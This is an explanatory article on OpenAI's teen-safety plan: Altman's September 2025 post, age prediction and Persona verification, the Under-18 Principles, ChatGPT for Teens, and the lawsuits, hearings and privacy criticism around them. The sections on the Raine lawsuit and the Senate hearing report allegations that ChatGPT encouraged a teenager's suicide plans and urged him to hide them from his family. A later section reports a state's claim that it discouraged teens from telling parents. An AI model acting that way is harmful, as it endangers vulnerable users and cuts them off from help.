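# Sam Altman's "Teen safety, freedom, and privacy" post and OpenAI's age-prediction plan

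## What the September 2025 post said and what prompted it

*Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* is a short post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It appeared on OpenAI's website on 16 September 2025 and discussed a conflict between three aims: keeping users' conversations private, letting users do what they like with the product, and protecting teenagers. Altman decided that adults would get wide freedom and privacy, but that for anyone under 18 safety would come before both. OpenAI would use software to estimate which users were under 18 and would treat doubtful cases as minors.

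OpenAI intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and up. Three weeks before the post, the company was sued over the death of a 16-year-old user, who was within that age range.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, of Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, then found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. On 26 August they sued in the Superior Court in San Francisco, naming Altman personally among the defendants. *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) makes seven claims. Two allege that the product's design was defective, and two that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. In each pair, one claim is for strict liability, under which a maker answers for a defect however careful it was, and the other is for negligence. The remaining three are a claim under California's unfair-competition law, a claim for wrongful death, and a "survival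 action", which lets a dead person's estate pursue claims he could have brought himself.

The core allegation is that ChatGPT validated and encouraged the boy's plans and helped him carry them out, as one of the family's legal teams summarized it in the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines also allege that OpenAI could have cut the conversations off with the technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

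OpenAI responded to the suit the same day with a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. *ChatGPT for teens is coming. Here's what to know* (Parker, 2025) dates the company's first announcement of parental controls to that day as well. Altman's post of 16 September does not mention the Raines, and OpenAI attributed its new measures to conversations with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. Vaishnavi J, a youth safety consultant and former head of youth policy at Meta, thought that lawsuits and bad headlines had forced the company to act, though she credited it with candour about the trade-offs (*Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, 2025). The timing favours her explanation but cannot show what OpenAI would have done without the suit.

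The case has moved slowly. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of the platform had caused his actions. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He objected that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT just as the company had programmed it to act, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

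The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen M. Murphy on 3 February, joined the Raines' case with eleven other suits over harm attributed to ChatGPT, several of them concerning adults. OpenAI supported the joining and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also halted all twelve cases until a judge took charge of the combined proceedings. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the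 law can hold the company responsible. There is no public sign of a verdict or a trial date in the Raines' case.

### The Senate hearing and other inquiries

A few hours after Altman's post appeared, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots and children, officially recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired the session, and five people testified. Three were parents: Matthew Raine; Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide; and a Texas mother who appeared as Jane Doe. Garcia and Doe were suing Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters and companions. The other two witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children and technology, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association. Hawley said he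 had also invited the companies, but none sent a representative.

Most of the testimony was about Character.AI and Meta, which Torney singled out as the worst companies in his organisation's tests. The testimony about OpenAI came from Raine. He said that on the day his son Adam died, Altman had given a public talk in favour of releasing AI systems and gathering feedback "while the stakes are relatively low", and he asked for whom the stakes were low. He also said that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week. He called on OpenAI to guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o at once.

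In the fuller *Written Testimony* he submitted, Raine (2025) said that OpenAI's systems had flagged Adam's messages for self-harm internally, and that in such cases the company called neither the parents nor the authorities. He cited an interview from the week before in which, by his account, Altman estimated that 1,500 people a week might be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. Altman's post, published the same day as the testimony, promised that, for minors only, OpenAI would contact parents and, in an emergency, the authorities.

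Near the end of the hearing, Hawley held up a copy of the post. He said it had come out that morning "just coincidentally" and summarized it as a promise that ChatGPT would improve. He then went through an exchange with Raine in which Adam wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning, and ChatGPT urged him not to let them. Hawley concluded that Congress could not trust the companies and should let victims sue them.

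The witnesses largely agreed with Altman on the need to distinguish minors from adults. Torney asked Congress to require "robust age assurance", a general term for any method of establishing a user's age, and Garcia wanted age checks strict enough to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Raine, however, called parental controls the bare minimum and said he would not want a 20-year-old addressed the way ChatGPT had addressed his son, either. If he is right, the problem is how the model responds to anyone in distress, and no method of sorting users by age will fix it.

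Two days after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents from OpenAI, Character.AI, Google, Meta and Snap, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). The letter to OpenAI was addressed to Altman, Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was also conducting an inquiry into how chatbots affect children; Claims Journal listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies involved. Vaishnavi J wrote that month that European regulators were using the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, to examine whether AI systems protect children adequately. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI, which they coordinated but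 filed separately, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

### What Altman promised

Altman began with privacy. He wrote that people tell chatbots increasingly personal things, and that an account with an AI service may become one of the most sensitive they ever have. He compared these conversations to those with a doctor or lawyer, which are legally privileged, meaning that they generally can't be disclosed to others or used in court. Altman wanted the same protection for conversations with AI and said that OpenAI was pressing policymakers for it. That protection would require a change in the law, but OpenAI was also developing security features to keep data private even from its own employees.

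The post then listed exceptions to this privacy. Automated systems would monitor for serious misuse, and OpenAI might pass the most serious cases to human reviewers. Altman's examples were threats to someone's life, plans to harm others, and society-wide harm such as a massive cybersecurity incident. He pointed out that privilege has exceptions too, but the analogy is loose here because lawyers do not normally run software over every client conversation to look for exceptions.

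His second principle was freedom, meaning that adults should be able to use OpenAI's tools as they want "within very broad bounds of safety". The company had been widening those bounds as its models became easier to steer. OpenAI's internal phrase for this was "Treat our adult users like adults". In Altman's first example, ChatGPT should not flirt much by default, but it should flirt with an adult who asks for it. In his second, which he called much harder, it should not give instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult with a short story in which a character dies by suicide.

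The third principle was the protection of teenagers, and for them Altman put safety ahead of both privacy and freedom. His reason was brief: the technology is new and powerful, and minors need significant protection from it. The commitments that followed differ in firmness, so the verbs matter:

- OpenAI is building an age-prediction system, which will estimate a user's age from how that person uses ChatGPT.
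- If there is doubt, OpenAI will default to the under-18 experience, meaning the stricter settings and rules that it applies to minors.
- In some cases or countries OpenAI may also ask for an identity document. Altman conceded that this compromises adults' privacy and called it a worthy trade-off.
- OpenAI will train ChatGPT not to flirt with minors, even if they ask.
- OpenAI will train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with minors, even in creative writing.
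- If a minor has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents. If it cannot reach them, it will contact the authorities in case of imminent harm.

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, gave more detail and used softer wording in places. It said that in an emergency OpenAI "may involve law enforcement" if it cannot reach a parent, whereas Altman wrote that the company will. Altman's trigger was suicidal ideation, while the companion post's was "acute distress", which could easily be a higher bar.

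The companion post also explained how OpenAI expected to reach parents. Parental controls, due by the end of September, would let a parent link their account to a teenager's through an email invitation. The parent could then help guide how ChatGPT responds, switch off features such as memory and chat history, set hours when the teenager cannot use the service, and be notified in a crisis. These controls all require a linked account, and neither post explained how OpenAI would find the parents of a teenager without one. Those parents are perhaps the least likely to know what their child is discussing; the Raines had thought that ChatGPT was a study tool.

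OpenAI acknowledged that predicting age "isn't easy to get right" and that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle with it. When it lacked confidence or information about a user's age, it would default to the under-18 experience. It would give adults ways to prove their age, but it did not describe them. OpenAI called age prediction a long-term project, gave no launch date, and said that parental controls would be the most reliable tool for families in the meantime.

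### Why everything depends on telling the groups apart

Altman presented the post's principles as conflicting, and he resolved the conflict by ranking them differently for adults and minors. Freedom and privacy come first for adults unless there is a serious risk of harm, while safety comes first for minors. Under this ranking, ChatGPT should help an 18-year-old write a story about a suicide but refuse the same request from a 17-year-old. The right response therefore depends on the user's age, which the request doesn't reveal, and OpenAI has three ways of determining it.

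Stated age is the age an account holder gives OpenAI. It is easy to collect but depends on the user's honesty, since a 15-year-old can enter an earlier year of birth. Age prediction is software that estimates from an account's details and use whether its holder is under 18. It asks the user for nothing and can run on every account, but it produces only a probability and has to examine the behaviour of adults as well as teenagers. Age verification, which the company Persona carries out for OpenAI, checks a user's age with a live selfie or an identity document. It provides firmer evidence but requires the user to hand over an image of their face or a document. Under the September 2025 plan, OpenAI would use prediction to separate teenagers from adults, and verification mainly to let adults correct a wrong classification.

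Vaishnavi J named Meta, YouTube, Roblox and TikTok among the platforms already moving toward age prediction. She argued that those services have other hurdles, such as app-store gates or credit-card checks, while for ChatGPT prediction is the first line of defence. That is a little overstated, since people also get ChatGPT's phone app from an app store. But it was fair of her to ask how accurate prediction must be when an error can mean treating a 13-year-old as an adult, and neither post gave a figure.

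The software can make two kinds of mistake. It can treat a minor as an adult, so that ChatGPT will flirt if asked and help write a story depicting a suicide, and OpenAI won't try to contact the parents if the teenager has suicidal thoughts. It can also give an adult the under-18 experience, which removes those freedoms, and the adult may have to show ID to get them back. Altman's rule is to default to the under-18 experience when in doubt, which accepts more mistakes about adults to make fewer about minors. The rule doesn't protect a teenager whom the software confidently takes for an adult.

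## OpenAI's position: sort users by age and apply different rules

OpenAI's argument starts from adolescent development. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four ways teenagers differ from adults: how they perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and regulate emotions. Material that an adult can weigh and put aside may therefore do more harm to a 14-year-old. OpenAI cites no studies there, but the American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's rules for teenagers, agrees on the main point. In a statement included in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the association's chief executive, Arthur C. Evans Jr, encouraged developers to be more protective of younger users. He also wanted trusted adults to supervise young people's use thoroughly, which OpenAI can make easier but can't do itself.

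If teenagers do differ in these ways, any single set of rules will be wrong for some users. If ChatGPT flirted with everyone who asked, some of them would be 13. If it flirted with no one, adults would lose a freedom because teenagers use the same product. A rule in between would still allow teenagers too much and restrict adults more than they need.

OpenAI's position allows for vulnerable adults, because its rules for minors add to rules that cover everyone. It has strengthened those general rules too. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it updated GPT-5 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT, to recognise distress better, and extended its general guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania. These changes partly answer Matthew Raine, who told the Senate that he would not want a 20-year-old to be spoken to the way ChatGPT had spoken to his son. But a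 20-year-old still gets freedoms that OpenAI considers unsafe for a 17-year-old.

OpenAI made this argument to lawmakers in its Teen Safety Blueprint of 6 November 2025, which it hoped they would use to write safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025) noted that senators were then introducing a bill to ban chatbots for minors. OpenAI proposed instead that teenagers keep access and companies protect them.

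OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) makes the same case to European regulators. OpenAI argues that access to safe AI should count as a right, and that AI is a tool for learning and building, unlike social media, which companies designed to hold attention. It therefore says governments should teach young people to use AI well rather than keep them away from it. It also says governments should require companies to tell teenagers from adults, apply the more protective settings when they can't tell confidently enough, and publish their child-safety policies.

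In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026), Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that in a given week, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. That category is very broad. "Information" could include a question about crash diets, and the figure doesn't show what else the same teenagers do with ChatGPT. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer safeguards to a ban, but the California bill O'Leary endorsed, SB 1119, would impose real obligations. It would require companies to determine users' ages and undergo independent audits, and would limit advertising targeted at young people.

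OpenAI prefers to predict users' ages because the alternatives look worse. Teenagers can lie about their age, and although checking everyone's documents would be more reliable, adults would have to show identification even to get help with a recipe. Prediction works largely from information that OpenAI already has. OpenAI knows little about people who use the free service without logging in, so it gives them a more protective version. Among other users, only those who dispute the result need to show their face or a document. This is probably the best argument for prediction, but it weakens if the software misjudges a large share of adults, because many would then end up showing documents anyway.

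### How age prediction works

OpenAI was in the early stages of releasing its age-prediction software by December 2025 and announced the rollout on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. It expected to launch in the European Union within weeks, but in May it still described that launch as coming soon. By November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* included arrangements for Italian users who verify their age to avoid further prediction, so the software had presumably reached Italy by then.

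A model uses signals from the account to estimate whether its holder is likely to be under 18. OpenAI listed several in January: the age the user stated, how long the account had existed, the hours when its holder was usually active, and patterns of use over time. The help page also lists the general topics the person talks about. OpenAI puts an account in the under-18 experience if the model estimates that the holder is likely to be under 18 or if the holder's stated age is 13 to 17, so a user who gives an adult date of birth at sign-up can still be placed there.

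In those two documents, OpenAI doesn't disclose what kind of model it uses, what data it trained the model on, how much weight each signal carries or how often it repeats the estimate. It gives no error rates. It also gives no threshold, so its rule about doubtful cases is hard to assess. Suppose the software estimates a 30% chance that an account belongs to a minor. OpenAI could treat that as doubt and apply the stricter settings, or treat the user as a probable adult and leave the account alone. The threshold may also change, since OpenAI says it is refining the model as it learns which signals help.

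A hypothetical misplaced adult shows what happens next. She is 24, training to teach mathematics, and gave her real date of birth when she joined. She asks ChatGPT mostly about school algebra, usually in the late afternoon. For some months she has the adult version. Then a new estimate suggests that she may be under 18, and OpenAI moves her account into the under-18 experience. (Whether those particular habits would tip the estimate is a guess, given how little OpenAI has published.)

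Her account stays open. She receives an email and a prompt inside ChatGPT inviting her to verify her age. If she ignores them, she can keep using ChatGPT for algebra and will see no ads from OpenAI, but she will have less access to graphic violence and to sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Her settings show the age category OpenAI assigned her. She can't fix the mistake by editing her date of birth there, so she chooses the option to verify her age, which takes her to Persona.

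Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. In Italy it may require both. An uploaded ID must show the user's name, photograph and date of birth, but the user may cover the ID number. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days of the check. OpenAI never receives either one, but it does receive the user's date of birth or an age estimate, which it keeps under its privacy policy. Once Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions, possibly after a short delay, and stops running age prediction on the account. If Persona doesn't confirm this, the restrictions can stay.

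In January OpenAI promised that users placed in the wrong version would "always" have a quick way to confirm their age with a selfie. But according to its help page, an adult can verify at any time if a new estimate has moved them out of the adult version, while availability varies for other accounts. OpenAI also acknowledges a bug that shows the option in its phone apps to people who can't use it. Some users may see a separate notice that requires verification, sometimes with a deadline.

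Where verification is available, adults can also use it to opt out of age prediction by showing Persona their face or passport. They can also email OpenAI to object to the use of their data. A teenager leaves the under-18 experience when a verified date of birth shows he has turned 18, or when OpenAI otherwise determines that he is an adult.

### The Under-18 Principles

The rules ChatGPT follows once OpenAI has classified an account come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave. The October edition ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System-level instructions, which only OpenAI can issue, rank second, followed by instructions from developers who build on its models and then those from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. OpenAI gave a user's age as an example of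 why it might vary the rules at the system level.

The December 2025 edition of the Model Spec applied that idea by allowing OpenAI's system to send the model an instruction, from outside the chat, to follow the Under-18 Principles in a particular conversation. That instruction overrides anything the user types, so a teenager shouldn't be able to cancel the rules by claiming to be 25.

The principles, which apply to users aged 13 to 17, rest on four commitments:

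- Put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.
- Encourage offline relationships and help from people the teenager can trust.
- "Treat teens like teens", neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults.
- Be transparent by setting clear expectations.

The first commitment changes ChatGPT's answers the most. The Model Spec generally aims to give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible, but for teenagers it puts safety ahead of freedom whenever the two conflict. The third commitment limits how ChatGPT may do this, because lecturing a teenager would be condescending even if it was right to refuse the request.

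OpenAI then names the subjects that need extra care: self-harm and suicide, romantic or sexualised roleplay, explicit or graphic content, dangerous activities and drugs, body image and disordered eating, and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. Extra care sometimes means refusal; according to the release notes, ChatGPT should refuse to take part in self-harm, sexualised or violent immersive roleplay, dangerous activities, drug misuse, or hiding harm. When there is a credible risk, it should offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

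The item about secrets is directly relevant to the exchange with Adam Raine that Senator Hawley described at the hearing. Under the December rules, ChatGPT should encourage a teenager in Adam's position to tell his family.

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to play her boyfriend and say what it loves about her. If she is 30, Altman's rule for adults applies, and ChatGPT should flirt with her as she asked. But in October 2025 OpenAI added a root rule for all users against language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model, so ChatGPT shouldn't suggest that she needs nobody else.

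If she is 15, ChatGPT should decline to play the part without scolding her. It could offer to talk about what she wants from a relationship, or suggest a friend or relative she might talk to. The answer should be the same if she then explains that she is rehearsing a school play and needs a Romeo, since the rules bar first-person romantic roleplay with minors even in fictional, historical or educational settings, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*. ChatGPT would play Romeo for the 30-year-old. It could still explain the scene to the 15-year-old, but she loses a legitimate way of practising it. The model would have to judge whether reading Shakespeare's lines back to her counts as roleplay.

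The principles describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in the October edition that the models in use did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Others can also apply the principles. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) turned them into a short set of instructions and tested it on 18 chatbots from OpenAI and other companies.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI relaunched the under-18 experience as ChatGPT for Teens and revised the principles again. The December rules had dealt with romance mainly as roleplay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the revision also covers how ChatGPT talks outside roleplay. With teenagers, it should avoid romantic language, do nothing to make them emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or feels anything.

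In the boyfriend example, ChatGPT therefore shouldn't soften its refusal by saying it cares about the girl but isn't allowed to show it. It also shouldn't tell a boy who returns to his homework after a week that it missed him. *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said her team had looked for cues from a model that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it.

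Much of the relaunch concerned schoolwork. When a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can suggest Study Mode, which works through a problem with guiding questions. Teenagers or parents can also set Study Hours, when that mode is on by default. Other additions include quizzes, reminders to take breaks, and a warning before a teenager uploads a sensitive image. These features fit OpenAI's claim that teenagers are better off with a suitable version of ChatGPT than with none, and they may also help the company sell to schools.

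OpenAI also applies age-based settings outside ChatGPT. According to its *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, the Atlas web browser turns on safe search for teenagers by default, and the Sora video app turns off endless scrolling for them by default and doesn't recommend their accounts to adults.

O'Leary wrote that teenagers can't switch off the basic protections of ChatGPT for Teens. Parental controls, which Vaishnavi J records OpenAI previewing on 29 September 2025, are separate from these protections. A parent and a teenager must both opt in to link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours and turn off memory, as OpenAI had planned. The parent can also reduce sensitive content and decide whether OpenAI may train its models on the teenager's conversations, but can't read them.

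Turning off ChatGPT's memory protects a teenager's privacy, but O'Leary argued that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and apply its safeguards consistently. A parent who turns it off to make ChatGPT safer may therefore weaken one of the protections.

Parental alerts are the exception to the teenager's privacy. OpenAI sends them to a linked parent in what it calls limited high-risk situations, such as signs of possible self-harm. In August it added alerts about eating disorders. It says it limits what it shares and focuses on moments when offline help may matter most. This is a compromise, because frequent, detailed alerts might lead teenagers to stop confiding in ChatGPT or refuse to link their accounts, while with too few alerts a parent might hear nothing before a crisis.

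### What OpenAI promised and what it built

Most of Altman's September 2025 commitments became working features or written rules. The exceptions mainly concern suicide, the subject of the Raines' lawsuit.

| Altman's commitment | What followed |
|---|---|
| Predict age from how people use ChatGPT | Rollout from January 2026, later in the EU |
| Default to the under-18 experience when in doubt | OpenAI repeats the policy but gives no threshold |
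| Ask for an identity document in some cases or countries | Persona checks a selfie, a document or both |
| Don't flirt with minors, even on request | A written rule since December 2025, wider since August 2026 |
| Don't discuss suicide or self-harm with minors, even in fiction | "Extra care" in discussion and limits on depictions |
| Try to contact the parents of a suicidal minor | Alerts to parents with linked accounts |
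| Contact the authorities if harm is imminent and parents can't be reached | Still being worked out on 29 September 2025; absent from the later documents discussed below |

Altman's rule on suicide was absolute. By December 2025 OpenAI was asking its models to take extra care when discussing the subject, which implies that they would discuss it. In January it listed depictions of self-harm among the content it would reduce for teenagers, which would include at least some fiction. The November 2026 help page repeats every item on that list except this one, though both lists give only examples. In the European blueprint, OpenAI asked regulators for a much weaker industry-wide minimum, that chatbots not *encourage* suicide or self-harm, though its own rules can be stricter than that.

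OpenAI was probably right to drop the absolute rule against talking about suicide with teenagers in conversation. A chatbot that won't discuss suicide can't ask a frightened 15-year-old what has happened or tell him where to find help. OpenAI's position on fiction is less clear. Altman ruled out fiction about suicide for teenagers, but OpenAI's later summaries leave room for a story that treats a suicide without graphic detail.

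OpenAI's more recent documents leave out Altman's commitment to contact the authorities. When OpenAI announced parental controls on 29 September 2025, it said it was working on a process for reaching law enforcement or emergency services if a life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. In December it wrote that ChatGPT urges teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources, which leaves the call to the teenager. Its January, May and August documents describe alerts to parents but don't mention OpenAI calling the police or an ambulance if no parent responds. OpenAI may have finished the process without including it in these documents, but a family reading them couldn't count on OpenAI to call for help.

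OpenAI has since narrowed its commitment to contact parents. Altman's version covered any user under 18 with suicidal thoughts. In its European blueprint, OpenAI proposed that companies notify parents by default only when a teenager expresses suicidal *intent* and the parents' accounts are linked to the teenager's. The linked-account requirement narrows the commitment more than the change from thoughts to intent does. O'Leary told Ortutay that the teen version should be safe even for families that don't use parental controls, but parents without a linked account get no alert. The teenager must agree to the link, so one who wants to hide his state of mind from his parents can decline it.

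## The objections: too little protection, too much intrusion, too little adult freedom

Child-safety groups objected to OpenAI's reliance on parents as soon as Altman's post appeared. Fairplay (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns to end marketing to children, published a statement that day from its executive director, Josh Golin. He said that calling something a teen version doesn't make it safe for teenagers, and that OpenAI was still leaving parents to manage their children's use of ChatGPT instead of giving them a safe platform. He added that OpenAI had not promised to collect less data from teenagers or make ChatGPT less human-like. He also accused the company of trying to undermine that day's Senate hearing and stall regulation.

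Other critics think the plan intrudes too far on everyone's privacy, and some adults think it restricted them without delivering the freedom Altman promised.

### The demand for proof

Vaishnavi J welcomed Altman's commitments in September 2025, but only as signals of intent. In her firm's tests of AI models, teenagers judged from the tone of a refusal whether the system was worth confiding in, so she worried that a curt refusal might send a lonely teenager somewhere riskier. A company that counts sessions and messages wouldn't notice this. She wanted academic researchers to have access to the platforms' data so they could study the effects independently.

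By August 2026, when ChatGPT for Teens came out, OpenAI had answered one of Golin's complaints by telling its models not to imply that they have feelings. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky agreed that a separate experience for minors was the right direction, but pointed out that a teenager can still set ChatGPT's style to "friendly" and turn up its warmth and enthusiasm. A chatbot could fully follow the new rule and still sound to a 14-year-old as if it cared about her.

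They also asked for figures on how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age, how many families have linked their accounts, how long alerts take, and how often the systems fail to send one. OpenAI had promised to include tests for under-18 users in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Such tests can show how a model treats users OpenAI has already identified as teenagers, but probably not how many teenagers it misses. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney complained that OpenAI has not published how often age prediction misses minors or wrongly treats adults as minors.

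OpenAI's most specific promise was about parental alerts. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before OpenAI notifies a parent, which it aims to do within an hour. Golin wanted to know how many chats they review each day and how long they spend on each. Torney noted that software still selects the chats they see, and that teenagers in the Netherlands or Singapore express distress differently from teenagers in the United States. Eating disorders could add a lot of work for reviewers, since a 2023 review of studies found that 22% of children and adolescents screened positive for disordered eating. Outsiders can't judge whether an hour is realistic without knowing how many accounts are linked.

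Golin objects that most parents never use parental controls, partly because companies make them hard to find. He wants OpenAI to set a default time limit that parents can change. Some evidence from other services supports his view. The Cybersafety Research Center tested 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and found that 51 didn't work as described or were difficult to use. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that teenagers without a linked parent have to set their own quiet hours on ChatGPT. The teenagers who most need a limit seem unlikely to do that.

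OpenAI answers that its basic protections apply even if a parent does nothing. That is true of the content rules but not of quiet hours or alerts. When Engadget asked how OpenAI would respond to harmful conversations about eating disorders on an unlinked account, the company didn't specify any action.

Some parents doubt that content rules address the main problem. McCloskey (2026) wrote in *There's only one way to make AI safe for kids* that, as a mother, she worried most about how AI affects teenagers' critical thinking and social development. Study Mode is partly a response to the concern about critical thinking, but Torney and Radesky asked how easily a frustrated student could get the answer by switching modes or logging out.

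Fairplay wanted OpenAI to stop aiming ChatGPT at minors until someone had proved it safe for them. Common Sense Media moved to a similar position in October 2026, when the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe version. The argument for waiting is that we normally expect a company to test a product before children use it, and that otherwise families discover the failures themselves. OpenAI replies that teenagers would lose a useful tool for learning.

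To ban teenagers, OpenAI would still have to identify them. A ban would protect those it identified from any failings in the teen version, but those it missed would still get the adult version. Adults mistaken for teenagers would also be worse off under a ban, since they would lose ChatGPT altogether until they proved their age.

### The state lawsuits

Golin complained in August 2026 that nothing held OpenAI accountable for its promises. State attorneys general were already trying to do so. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue the company, and it also named Altman as a defendant. The suit accuses them of deceptive trade practices, negligence and product liability violations, according to Gold's *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said Altman had been "very central" to pushing some of the most harmful features,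 the Miami Herald reported.

Florida alleges in its complaint that OpenAI directs safety messages at families and assures parents that teenagers can use ChatGPT safely. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes a LinkedIn advertisement that promised "always-on teen safety protections". Florida says minors actually use ChatGPT with no parental oversight. It objects that the free version has no age verification, that OpenAI doesn't require a child's account to be linked to a parent's, and that even linked parents get alerts only in limited situations and can't ask to see what their child has written. *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman, claims ChatGPT put children at risk* reports that Uthmeier complained on the day of the filing that the child, not the parent, controls whether the protections are in place.

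OpenAI replied that it had built safety for minors into ChatGPT, citing the protective version, age prediction, the cautious default and the tools for parents. It added that pointing to this work "will not bring a child back".

Florida overstates its case in places. Its claim of "no parental oversight" doesn't fit its own description of linked accounts and alerts, and Uthmeier's remark is true of linking but not of the basic protections, which teenagers can't switch off. But a deception claim depends on whether OpenAI's statements misled people, not on whether its system is useless. OpenAI tells parents the protections are "always-on", yet a minor whom the system mistakes for an adult doesn't get them. Such failures help the states more when OpenAI has advertised its safeguards firmly.

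In June a coalition of 42 states also subpoenaed OpenAI, after warning it and four other AI companies in December 2025 to protect vulnerable users, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Seven of them have Republican attorneys general (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia), according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eighth is Arizona.

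Those states rely on their consumer-protection laws and allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. Arkansas and Montana accuse OpenAI of unlawfully collecting data from minors. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Matthew Raine told the Senate something similar about his son.

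OpenAI answered that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, that "no system can be perfect", and that it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the allegations may concern events before ChatGPT for Teens came out in August. If so, the states could prove that OpenAI misled families earlier without showing that the current version is unsafe. The states said it was far from clear that the new version is any less dangerous.

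### The cost to privacy

Fairplay saw too little protection in the September 2025 plan, while 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* called the new measures "more strict and invasive". Altman had already written on X that he didn't expect everyone to agree with the trade-offs.

Prediction affects more people's privacy than ID checks do, because OpenAI has to analyse adults' accounts as well as teenagers'. Vaishnavi J wrote that this edges closer to surveillance, but that collecting less data could make the predictions less accurate and leave younger teenagers unprotected. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* inferred from the word "prediction" that OpenAI had already analysed its users' data and probably knew their ages. That doesn't follow, because a company can hold data for years without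 using it to estimate anyone's age. Still, people who gave OpenAI their conversations to get answers may reasonably object when it uses those conversations to classify them by age.

An adult whom the software mistakes for a teen must then either use the teen version or provide a selfie or identity document. OpenAI responds on its help page that age prediction itself doesn't force anyone to verify their age. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* accepts that documents and biometric checks are more reliable, but warns that they require users to hand over a great deal of sensitive information. It sees less danger at OpenAI, which the press and regulators are watching, than at smaller AI companies.

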